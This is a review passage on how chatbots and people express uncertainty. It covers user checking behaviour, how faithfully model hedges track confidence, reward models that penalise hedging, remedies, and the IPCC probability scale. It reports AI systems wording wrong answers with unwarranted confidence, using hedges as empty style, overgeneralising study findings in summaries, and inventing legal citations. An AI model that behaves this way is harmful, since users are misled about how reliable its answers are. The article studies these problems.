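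A language model labelled users' replies as checking, challenging or accepting. Checking meant asking for evidence, grounds or confirmation, and challenging meant disputing the answer or offering a different one. For example, if a chatbot writes that, according to an official notice, applications close on Friday, a user who asks where the notice says so is checking, one who replies that it says Monday is challenging, and one who moves on to ask about the application form is accepting. Replies that both checked and challenged counted as challenging. The model excluded exchanges in which the answer made no checkable claim or the reply didn't engage with it, which left 368,644 exchanges. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of the "checking" labels and 92% of a sample of the "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

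Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. Biswas and Lin compared answers with and without various kinds of wording, adjusting for opening topic, answer length, model and stage of the conversation. They report relative risk ratios, which show how the ratio of one user response to another changes when the wording is present. For example, if 100 users check an answer without uncertainty wording for every 700 who accept it, a ratio of 1.10 means that 110 check an answer with such wording for every 700 who accept it.

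| Wording in the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Strong confidence | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Uncertainty, in technical help only | 1.08 | 0.86 |

Biswas and Lin found that uncertainty wording was only weakly associated with more checking. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, first-person hedges were associated with a much larger rise in reported checking. This may be partly because those hedges opened a short answer, whereas Biswas and Lin's method counted a hedge anywhere in a reply of any length. Hedges may also be too common in real conversations to stand out. The method found uncertainty wording in 62% of Grok's answers, although only about 72% of the examples that a reviewer inspected across the two collections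 were genuine.

In technical help, the balance tilted further towards checking, with a ratio of 1.26 between checking and challenging. This was mostly because users challenged hedged answers less often, as checking was only slightly more common. One possible explanation is that people with technical problems get quick feedback. If a suggested command fails, a user may contradict the AI if it said the command would work, but ask a question if it said only that the command might work. The records can't confirm this because they don't show what happened on the user's computer.

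The records also don't suggest that users generally become warier as a conversation goes on. The share of replies that checked or challenged an answer stayed roughly the same throughout. Users who had just questioned one answer were about 25 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of that gap reflects differences between conversations, since users questioned nearly everything in some and almost nothing in others. Users could still have become better at choosing which answers to question without questioning more of them. Biswas and Lin couldn't test this because they didn't know which answers were wrong.

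### What the experiment and the records miss

Li and Steyvers controlled the AI's confidence, so they can be fairly sure what their participants learned from. But the participants saw percentages, received instant feedback and had no useful opinion of their own about the dots. Chatbot users mostly read words, seldom find out the right answer so quickly and often know something about the subject.

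Biswas and Lin studied real users reading worded answers, but their ratios show only associations. A difficult question might lead the model to hedge and the user to ask for more evidence, even if the user ignored the hedge. People who make their conversations public may also differ from those who don't.

The records also miss checks that users make outside the chat. Someone who reads a hedged answer, confirms it in a textbook and then asks the next question counts as accepting the answer. This gap could be large. Anthropic, which makes Claude, surveyed 129 participants in its Claude Academy for *How people check Claude's work* and found that checking usually meant comparing the work with something external. People who take such courses may check more than most users, but if others check in the same way, chat records will understate the effect of hedges.

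The same difficulty affects Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, which found that users questioned Claude less when it produced finished work such as a document or code. They were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude for its reasoning. Polished work may make people less careful, but they may also be testing the code or editing the document outside the conversation.

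### Invoking a source and showing one

A chatbot can also sound reliable by mentioning research, experts or official reports. Biswas and Lin found these mentions in 31.9% of answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. Answers that mentioned an authority were hardly more likely than others to include a web address.

The true gap is probably smaller. A reviewer judged only about two-thirds of a small sample of the detected appeals genuine, which would reduce the share to about 21% and the ratio to 16 to 1. Some users may also have seen sources missing from the records, since the ChatGPT and Gemini records lack the separate source lists that Perplexity's and Grok's include. Even in Perplexity's records, about 40% of the answers that seemed to cite a source had no link or source attached.

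"Research suggests" can work like a booster even without a word for certainty. It implies that evidence exists but gives readers no way to find it. A link lets them compare the answer with something outside the chat, which is often the closest they can get to feedback. In an analysis that adjusted for the model used in less detail, users were more likely to check answers with web addresses (ratio 1.73) and to challenge them (ratio 1.86). The links may have given users grounds for questions, or users who were already suspicious may have asked for the links.

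A specific reference can still be false. In Mata v. Avianca, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had cited cases that an AI system had made up. But a reader can look up a named case and find that it doesn't exist, while "research suggests" gives them nothing to look up.

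## Whether the hedges in models' answers track their errors

Chatbot users mostly have to rely on a model's "probably" as stated. This works only if the wording matches the model's internal confidence and that confidence tracks its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found that internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but tests since 2024 suggest that models' wording leaves out much of this information.

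### Measuring confidence and wording

Companies often hide the probabilities a model gives its possible answers, so most tests of hedging measure internal confidence by how often repeated samples agree. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) splits each answer into separate claims and has the model answer the same question 20 more times. A second model checks each claim against each new answer. The claim scores 1 if the new answer supports it, 0 if the new answer conflicts with it and 0.5 if the check is inconclusive. The average of these scores is the model's confidence in that claim. With 15 supporting answers, 3 conflicting ones and 2 inconclusive ones, the confidence is 16/20, or 0.8.

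Researchers start with human raters to score how certain wording sounds. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four models write answers at five levels of confidence. Crowdworkers rated 10,000 of these answers from 0 to 100, with five ratings per answer. The researchers dropped about three-quarters of the ratings because they fell too far from the average for their level, and kept the 1,622 answers that still had at least three. Some of the dropped ratings were careless, such as a 100 for a refusal to answer. But the filter must also have removed honest disagreement, since Tao and colleagues say that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean either 30% or 70%. The scores therefore describe a typical reader and leave out much of the variation among real readers.

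Human ratings are too slow and expensive for large tests, so researchers use an AI judge instead. Tao and colleagues trained a small model whose scores were typically off from the human average by about 7 points. GPT-5, using a prompt from earlier research, was off by about 17. In *MetaFaith*, the scores from the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, correlated at 0.67 with human ratings of short answers, so its individual scores are rough.

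### The faithfulness score

*MetaFaith* scores an answer by how far its wording departs from the model's internal confidence:

F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |D − C|

N is the number of claims, D is the certainty of each claim's wording and C is the internal confidence in it. Suppose a model makes three claims about the Suez Canal:

| Claim | Wording (D) | Internal confidence (C) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1869. | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
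| It almost certainly joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| It may have taken ten years to build. | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.4/3, or about 0.13, so the answer scores about 0.87. Despite this high score, a reader who only wanted the date got the one claim that was worded far too confidently.

The formula ignores whether answers are correct, so a model that is consistently wrong and never hedges still scores a perfect 1. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, when they gave very hard expert questions to a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The wording of its reasoning averaged 0.68 for certainty, and its internal confidence averaged between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the measure. Only 6% of its final answers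 were right. Some of the gap arises because individual steps can be sound even when the final answer is wrong, but a reader who judged the answer by the tone of the reasoning would have been badly misled.

To compare models, *MetaFaith* sorts answers into ten bands of internal confidence and gives each band equal weight. Otherwise, a model with high confidence in most of its answers could score well by never hedging. For answers with a single claim, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because its score in each band equals its confidence there, and those confidence levels average about 0.5 across the ten bands.

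A model that phrased every answer as a fifty-fifty guess would score about 0.75, because its wording would be off by a quarter of the scale on average. Readers could not use its hedges to tell which answers to doubt. A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 could therefore come from hedging everything, so researchers also need to check whether the wording varies with the model's confidence.

### What the tests found

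*Relying on the Unreliable* tested nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models in 2023 on multiple-choice exam questions. Without a special prompt, only 5% of answers contained any wording about certainty. When prompts asked for such wording, most of the models used confident wording more often than hedges. Of the confidently worded answers, 47% were wrong, compared with about 68% of the hedged ones, so the wording still carried some information about accuracy.

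Models have since become more accurate, so their confidently worded answers are safer to believe. In Rathi and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong much less often, though the questions weren't the same. But models still tend to leave hedges out. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on ten sets of questions ranging from trivia to mathematics. When the models weren't asked to express uncertainty, their average faithfulness ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, about what a model would get by never hedging. The lowest scores may be partly an artefact, because some confidence bands had few or no answers. Simple requests to express uncertainty raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even with the best request for each model and set of questions.

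Readers need hedges to track a model's errors as well as to be faithful. Tao and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. They measured discrimination, which is how well the wording separates correct answers from wrong ones; guessing scores 50%. They counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence.

| Discrimination on SimpleQA | Default wording | Asked to hedge when unsure | Asked for a number |
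|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76% | 81% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 82% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 57% | 56% |

GPT-5's default wording was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Its stated percentages scored 72%, so it could partly distinguish them, but asking it to hedge barely helped. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4's percentages were useless, while its hedges became very informative when a prompt asked for them. A user can't assume that asking for hedges or percentages will work on every model. GPT-5 mini's default wording did well on SimpleQA but scored only 54% and 57% on two other sets of questions.

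Tao and colleagues also found that GPT-5's hedges improved substantially when it reasoned for longer before answering. Gani and colleagues studied the reasoning text itself, comparing ordinary versions of two small models with versions trained on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the training added hesitation and self-correction to Llama's text and cut the certainty of its wording from 0.80 to 0.46, but its internal confidence rose slightly. These results are compatible, since reasoning could improve the hedges in a final answer even if a "wait, maybe" in the reasoning means little. However, someone who judges a model's confidence by reading its reasoning could easily be misled.

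Gani and colleagues also found that three measures of internal confidence disagreed about the same text. Across whole passages of reasoning, certainty of wording had a correlation of 0.63 with confidence based on word probabilities, but only 0.10 with confidence based on repeated samples. The first figure may be inflated, because word probabilities partly reflect the phrasing itself. The disagreement affects all this research because a model may have no single level of confidence for its words to match.

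Hedges can also be a matter of style, so more hedging doesn't always mean more information. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by four recent models with 150 by people. Phrases that sound uncertain but give no grounds for doubt were about twice as frequent per sentence in the models' essays. The prompt had told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may have encouraged such phrases, and an AI did the labelling.

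### Whether "probably" means the same across subjects

A model might use "probably" differently from people but still use it consistently. If its "probably" always meant 90% confidence, readers could learn that, much as Li and Steyvers' participants learned to correct for an overconfident AI. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contained it. Then they checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the phrase again.

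The predictions were off by 8 to 16 points on average for new questions from the same set, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points for a different set. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26. If its "probably" corresponds to 80% confidence on trivia, the same word could easily correspond to 55% on another subject, and readers couldn't tell from the wording.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, seems to do much better, with errors of 8 and 12 points. But it used all its phrases at similar levels of confidence. If "probably" and "possibly" mean about the same thing, their meanings will be easy to predict on any subject, but readers will learn very little from the choice between them.

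Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across subjects, largely because unhedged answers usually ranked above hedged ones. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged answers, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It therefore makes sense for readers to pay more attention to whether an answer is hedged than to which hedge it uses.

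The confidence behind a phrase also tended to be higher on question sets where the model was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.63 for GPT-5. An answer marked "probably" is therefore more likely to be right on an easy subject than on a hard one. Readers may make some allowance for this, as they do for common events, but they would have to know which subjects the model is more accurate on, and these aren't always the ones people find easy.

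*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious, though the odds may matter most in those cases.

### Why training favours a confident tone

Developers often train models on people's choices between answers by using a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested one reward model on short answers to questions about capital cities. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with boosters 0.82 and answers with hedges −1.86. A model trained to maximize these scores would learn to leave out both hedges and boosters.

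The human choices behind such judges showed a much weaker preference against hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the answers people rejected and 4.5% of those they preferred. The judge may have turned a slight dislike into a heavy penalty, although it was tested on very short answers and the human choices covered all kinds of text. The dislike isn't necessarily a bias, because if hedged answers are wrong more often, a rater who cares only about accuracy will reject them more often.

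Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks reward guessing, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 100 questions that a model has a 10% chance of guessing right, guessing earns about 10 points and answering "I don't know" earns none. A developer who wants a high score will therefore prefer the model that guesses.

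A penalty for wrong answers changes this. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a training method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. With a chance p of being right, answering is worthwhile only when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With λ = 100, which the paper suggests for medical diagnosis, it needs to be about 99% sure. With no penalty, it should always answer.

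This pressure affects refusals more than hedges. If a benchmark checks only the date, "probably 1869" earns the same point as "1869", so hedging doesn't change the model's score. A penalty for wrong answers could make a model refuse more often without making its "probably" any more informative.

Some developers penalise hedges on purpose, because a model can also exploit a judge by hedging too much. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images and allows roughly one hedge per 90 words. Each extra hedge cuts the reward by about 10%, and five cut it by about 39%. The penalty discourages models from avoiding errors by being vague about everything. But it applies whether or not the hedges are justified, so a description of a blurred photograph gets the same allowance as a description of a sharp one.

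*Relying on the Unreliable* found that models used more hedges than boosters before training on human preferences and more boosters than hedges afterwards. *MetaFaith*, however, provides some evidence against blaming this training for unfaithful hedging. Two models that had learned only from text were less faithful than the versions trained to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.52 with the extra training, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 0.45 to 0.51.

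But a model can score about 0.5 by never hedging, so those gains don't show that the hedges became more informative. Correlations in the same paper suggest that the hedges may have become less informative. The correlation between Llama's wording and its internal confidence, calculated from averages for each set of questions, fell from 0.65 before the extra training to −0.09 after it. For Tulu 3 8B, it fell from 0.40 before training on preferences to −0.08 after. Qwen's correlation was weak in both versions. These averages can't show how wording and confidence vary from one answer to the next, but they fit the idea that this training can weaken the link between the two.

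### Prompts, training and rewriting

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. *MetaFaith* uses one that describes the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. On a set of trivia questions, this raised GPT-4o mini's faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to 0.73. Prompts that gave the examples without the description did nearly as well, reaching about 0.69 and 0.67. Human raters preferred the *MetaFaith* answers to answers from a prompt that simply asked for hedges 83% of the time. Since both prompts asked for hedges, this doesn't show that people prefer hedged answers to plain ones.

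Some of the improvement may come from hedging everything, which could also produce a score of about 0.75. When Liu and Cohan tried a similar prompt on four models, the phrases became less distinct. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread in confidence between phrases fell by more than half. In tests by Gani and colleagues, similar prompts made reasoning models more accurate but not more faithful.

Training can go further. The method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures a model's confidence in its own answers, adds hedges to match and trains the model on the results. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, instead have the model put a confidence score beside each sentence and reward it when the score is close to its agreement over repeated samples. The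 model also has to predict what share of its scores will be close. If P is the predicted share and A the actual share, the method calculates

Z = 1 − (P − A)²

When an answer is more faithful than average, training multiplies that part of its learning signal by 1 + Z. A model that predicts 0.9 when the actual share is 0.6 gets a Z of 0.91, so that part of the signal nearly doubles. Another model then replaces the scores with suitable hedges.

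The method trained on trivia questions only, but the researchers tested it on ten sets of questions:

| Average faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Training on answers with matched hedges | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Rewards without self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Rewards with self-prediction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, with scores turned into hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

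Qwen's figures are a safer guide to the size of the gain than Llama's, because Llama's starting scores are identical to those in *MetaFaith*, which used an older version of the measure. Uniform hedging probably doesn't explain the final scores, since the trained models were about as faithful when their confidence was low as when it was high. They also kept their accuracy, whereas training on matched hedges cut Qwen's from 55% to 38%. Self-prediction may not account for the whole gain, because the multiplier nearly doubles the signal for faithful answers even when the prediction is mediocre, and that could help by itself.

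These small trained models hedged more faithfully than much stronger models that had only a *MetaFaith* prompt, so greater ability evidently doesn't make hedging faithful by itself. Of the stronger models, GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) matches hedges to how often similar answers have been right, because a model that faithfully expresses its confidence can still be confidently wrong. The method estimates confidence in an answer and corrects the estimate using earlier answers that the researchers have marked right or wrong. It then looks up hedges that express the corrected level and has another model rewrite the answer. For example, a model might answer "1859" in 18 of 20 samples, when answers with that much agreement have been right only 60% of the time. A faithful hedge would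 express 90% confidence, but this method would aim for 60%.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five open models and three sets of questions. It worked best when the confidence estimate came from agreement across repeated samples. Calibration error in the wording then fell by 45% to 59%. A second measure, which penalises wrong answers worded in a way readers would agree sounds sure, fell by about 66% on two sets but only 22% on the third, a broad multiple-choice exam. Yeh and colleagues call this measure "faithfulness", but it compares the wording with whether the answer is correct, not with the model's internal confidence.

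The correction also helped on subjects other than the one it came from, which matters because a chatbot's maker can't grade answers on every topic. But sampling 20 answers to write one takes a lot of computation. The researchers scored the wording with three small language models instead of human readers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would catch more errors.

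## Probability words with fixed meanings in climate science

Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a model's hedges can vary considerably between subjects. People who write for governments have had similar trouble interpreting each other's wording, and some have tried to solve it by giving each probability word a fixed range of probabilities. The best-known scale belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Researchers have tested it on readers in many countries, so there is evidence of what a fixed scale can and can't do.

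### A serious possibility

The idea is older than the IPCC. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes an American intelligence report of March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that had worked on the text, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

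Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, decided to draw up a table. They began with eleven phrases and gave each its own odds, but soon saw that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five grades:

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
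| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

They used "possible" only for events whose odds analysts couldn't estimate. They ruled out modifying it, as in "serious possibility", because that suggested odds without stating them.

The table never became official. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that many readers would miss such precision no matter how carefully analysts wrote, and Kent admitted they had a point. He also wondered who would tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had just added to a draft wasn't allowed. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that people broadly agreed about "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed about much else.

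### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC has had more success in getting its authors to use a common vocabulary. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, give these meanings:

| Term | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
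| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and "likely" strictly sets only a minimum of about 66%. A reader may reasonably guess from the choice of "likely" over "very likely" that the chance is between 66% and 90%, but the definition doesn't guarantee that.

A separate scale rates the quality of the knowledge behind a finding. Authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They can then combine these judgments into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". These levels aren't probabilities, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean a 50% chance.

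The rule connecting the scales matters more than the exact cut-offs. Authors should generally use a probability word by itself only when their confidence is high or very high. If they know only the direction of a change, or have weak evidence, they should give a confidence level or describe the evidence and agreement. They also shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. A writer can justify "50%" for a fair coin toss, but not for a question nobody has studied. Where the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact, without a qualifier.

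Even a defined vocabulary can change. In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC attached numbers to its confidence levels. The 2010 guidance kept the same words but removed the numbers, so "high confidence" has had two official meanings. If a language model is trained on both sets of reports, its training data contains both meanings.

### Who chooses the words

Each chapter's lead authors choose the words. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn them that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. This would have revealed the disagreement on Kent's board. Each chapter must also include a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning behind each key finding.

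Many other people can then object. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for an IPCC workshop, describes a process that can take three to four years. Outside experts comment on the first full draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Authors have to answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers. For the sixth assessment's report on cutting emissions, experts and governments together submitted 32,000 comments. Review Editors check that authors have considered the comments and help keep the wording consistent. Finally, governments approve the summary line by line.

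The ratings are still not uniform despite this checking. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. Miersch and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, add in *Operationalising the IPCC Uncertainty Guidance for Climate Policy Evaluation* (2026) that confidence levels often rest on expert judgment instead of a transparent, repeatable process. They recommend an updated framework for evaluating climate policies.

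The seventh assessment seems to be using the 2010 guidance. Skea and colleagues still pointed authors to it in February 2026, in a briefing the IPCC hasn't endorsed. The workshop aimed partly to advise on how systematic reviews could strengthen the treatment of uncertainty. But the IPCC (2026) scheduled the first expert review of its physical science report for 10 August to 2 October, so a new scale would now reach the report's authors halfway through their work.

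### How readers understand the scale

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words as the IPCC defines them. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the 2007 report, a few of them altered, and asked what probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the IPCC's table at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside every probability word, either the IPCC's range or a narrower part of it.

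Having the table available helped only a little. Participants gave a lowest and highest plausible value for each word. The share of these ranges that fell entirely within the IPCC's range for that word was about 6% without the table and about 14% with it.

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, words alone | Median estimate, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
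| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |

The "words alone" column combines the group without the table and the group that could open it. Their estimates were too close to 50%, especially for the more extreme words. A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%, and the typical reader took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance. Readers who make these mistakes will underestimate probable harms and overestimate remote ones.

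The wording of the sentences could explain some of the trouble at the low end. The researchers had reworded several findings to get enough examples, and three of the six "unlikely" and "very unlikely" sentences contained a double negative, such as a claim that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, and interpretations of "very likely" drifted too, so the double negatives probably aren't the main cause.

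Putting the range beside the word cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's meaning from 53% to 41%. That's a useful gain from a small change, but 41% is still high when most of those readers could see the IPCC's range in the sentence or infer it from a narrower one. The width of the printed range also affected readers' answers. For "very likely", participants gave a range of about 11 points when they saw a narrow range and 23 points when they saw the full one.

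The same drift appears outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, the public's readings were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numbers beside the words again brought readings closer to the IPCC's meanings, and also made them more similar across languages. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, the share who read the words as the IPCC does rose from 27% to 40%. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers departed further from the official meanings than British readers did, and varied more among themselves. As with the hedges that Rathi and colleagues tested, a translated word may not convey the same degree of certainty as the original.

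It's less clear why people ignore a range they can see. FERN reports that one of the study's authors thinks people's opinions about climate change affect how they read the words. In the Illinois experiment, though, attitudes to climate change had no consistent relationship with people's interpretations. Habit may explain more, because readers have used "likely" in conversation for decades and have only just learned the IPCC's definition.

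Budescu therefore wants to change the definitions as well as print them. He and his colleagues based new cut-offs on how Americans said they use the words in daily life, then applied them to British and Australian readings of IPCC sentences. About 40% of those readings matched the new cut-offs, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. He also recommends non-overlapping ranges, like Kent's, so "likely" might mean 60–85%. The drawback is that "likely" would then have different meanings in old and new reports.

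IPCC authors disagreed about whether the findings called for change. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for the news site SciDev.Net, quote one who thought the panel should consider the study carefully. Another saw no need for change, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the current wording and none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood it, since nobody on Kent's board had objected either.

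### Hedges in research articles

The studies that IPCC authors assess have no such key, so when biologists write that their results "may indicate" something, the phrase has no defined probability. The linguist Ken Hyland, in *Hedging in Scientific Research Articles* (1998), argues that these hedges help writers negotiate with their peers. A finding becomes accepted knowledge only if other researchers take it up, so a writer who uses "these results suggest" leaves colleagues room to disagree and has less to retract if the claim fails. The hedge can also be accurate, because the data support only a weaker claim.

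Specialists can often tell these uses apart because they know the methods, the rival groups and how boldly people in the field usually write, but outsiders usually can't. Some academic hedges would also fail the test of whether the writer would drop them once certain, since a researcher who is privately sure may still write "suggest" out of courtesy to a rival.

Hedging in academic papers also changes over time. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, cite evidence that hedges have become less common over two decades, while promotional words such as "groundbreaking" have become more common. Language models learned from papers written under all these conventions, as well as from IPCC reports. When a model writes that a treatment "may" work, the reader cannot know which convention, if any, the word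 follows.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust or attention

Scientists sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear the public will stop trusting them. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether this fear is justified in five surveys with 5,780 people in Britain. Participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people or of tigers in India. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and some saw it with a sentence saying it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

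A range slightly lowered trust in the figure and had no significant effect on trust in its source. The verbal statement lowered trust in the figure more and also slightly lowered trust in the source. In the last survey, run with readers of a BBC News article, the effects on trust were too small to be significant.

The range also gave more information than the words did, so the comparison doesn't test only numbers against words. "Somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess whether the figure could be off by 1% or 30%, and some will guess high. Gaertig and Simmons found much the same with advisers. People rated them lower for being "not sure" but not for giving a range. Both results favour having models state how large the uncertainty is when the size is known.

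Uncertainty can also affect how widely people share a finding. Stavrova and colleagues analysed over two million Twitter posts from 2017 to 2023 that contained phrases such as "study shows" or "new paper". They used a language model trained on scientific findings to score each post for uncertainty. Users whose posts were one standard deviation more uncertain than average received about 10% fewer retweets. Among posts by the same user, a comparison that rules out differences in fame or style between people, the drop was about 4%. Users with one standard deviation more followers received 66% more retweets.

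The uncertainty scores were rough. They correlated with human ratings at 0.42 on 100 posts that the researchers had picked from the two extremes, where agreement should be easiest. Posts about shaky findings may also be duller for reasons unrelated to their wording.

The researchers' experiment with 292 people avoided that last problem by changing only the wording. ChatGPT wrote two versions of each of ten posts. In one pair, a study either "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic helps the body absorb protein or "suggests" that it "might potentially" do so. People trusted the uncertain versions less and were less willing to share them, though both effects were fairly small. No one saw a version without hedges or boosters, so the result could mean that hedges put people off, that boosters attract them, or both. The result also doesn't show harm, since a finding that might not be true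 arguably should spread more slowly. The harm comes when people favor an overconfident account of a finding over a careful one.

### Summaries that lose the limits of a study

Many people now learn about research through AI summaries, which can remove uncertainty without adding boosters. Suppose a paper reports that a drug reduced headaches in a trial of 200 adults. Summarizing this as "the drug reduces headaches" changes the tense and omits the trial, which turns a result about those adults into a claim about everyone.

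Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the original texts. Most of the models drew such conclusions, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

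The odds of a broad generalisation were also nearly five times (4.85) as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. The difference in how often they overgeneralised is smaller than that. If 20% of human summaries did so, the odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 4.85 gives about 1.2 to 1, or 55% of the models' summaries. That would be less than three times as many, though still a large difference. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the trend at the time gave no reason to expect that more capable models would avoid the problem.

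Skea and colleagues note that some people already use language models to read IPCC reports. A summary that turns "likely" into a flat statement, or drops "medium confidence", discards a judgment reached through several years of review. A model can copy the IPCC's word and put the range beside it, as in "likely (66–100%)", without estimating any probability itself.

### A fixed scale for models' own claims

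A model has more difficulty using such a scale for its own answers, because it needs a reliable probability for each claim. Skea and colleagues state flatly that AI can't assign confidence or likelihood ratings. They cite research in which general-purpose models tended to be overconfident and specialised ones struggled to capture the reasoning behind the IPCC's confidence levels. This shows that those models did the job badly, not that no model could do it. Their better argument is that the ratings draw on expert knowledge that may not yet be in print, so a model can't have read it.

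For everyday questions, the main obstacle is the shift between subjects that Liu and Cohan measured. For every model they tested, the shift averaged more than ten percentage points, which is the width of the IPCC's "very likely" range. A model given only the table and an instruction to follow it could easily write "very likely" about claims it holds with 70% confidence.

It would be safer to choose the word based on a number. Yeh and colleagues' method already comes close to this by looking up hedges that match a corrected confidence estimate. A developer could replace the method's list of hedges with a published scale.

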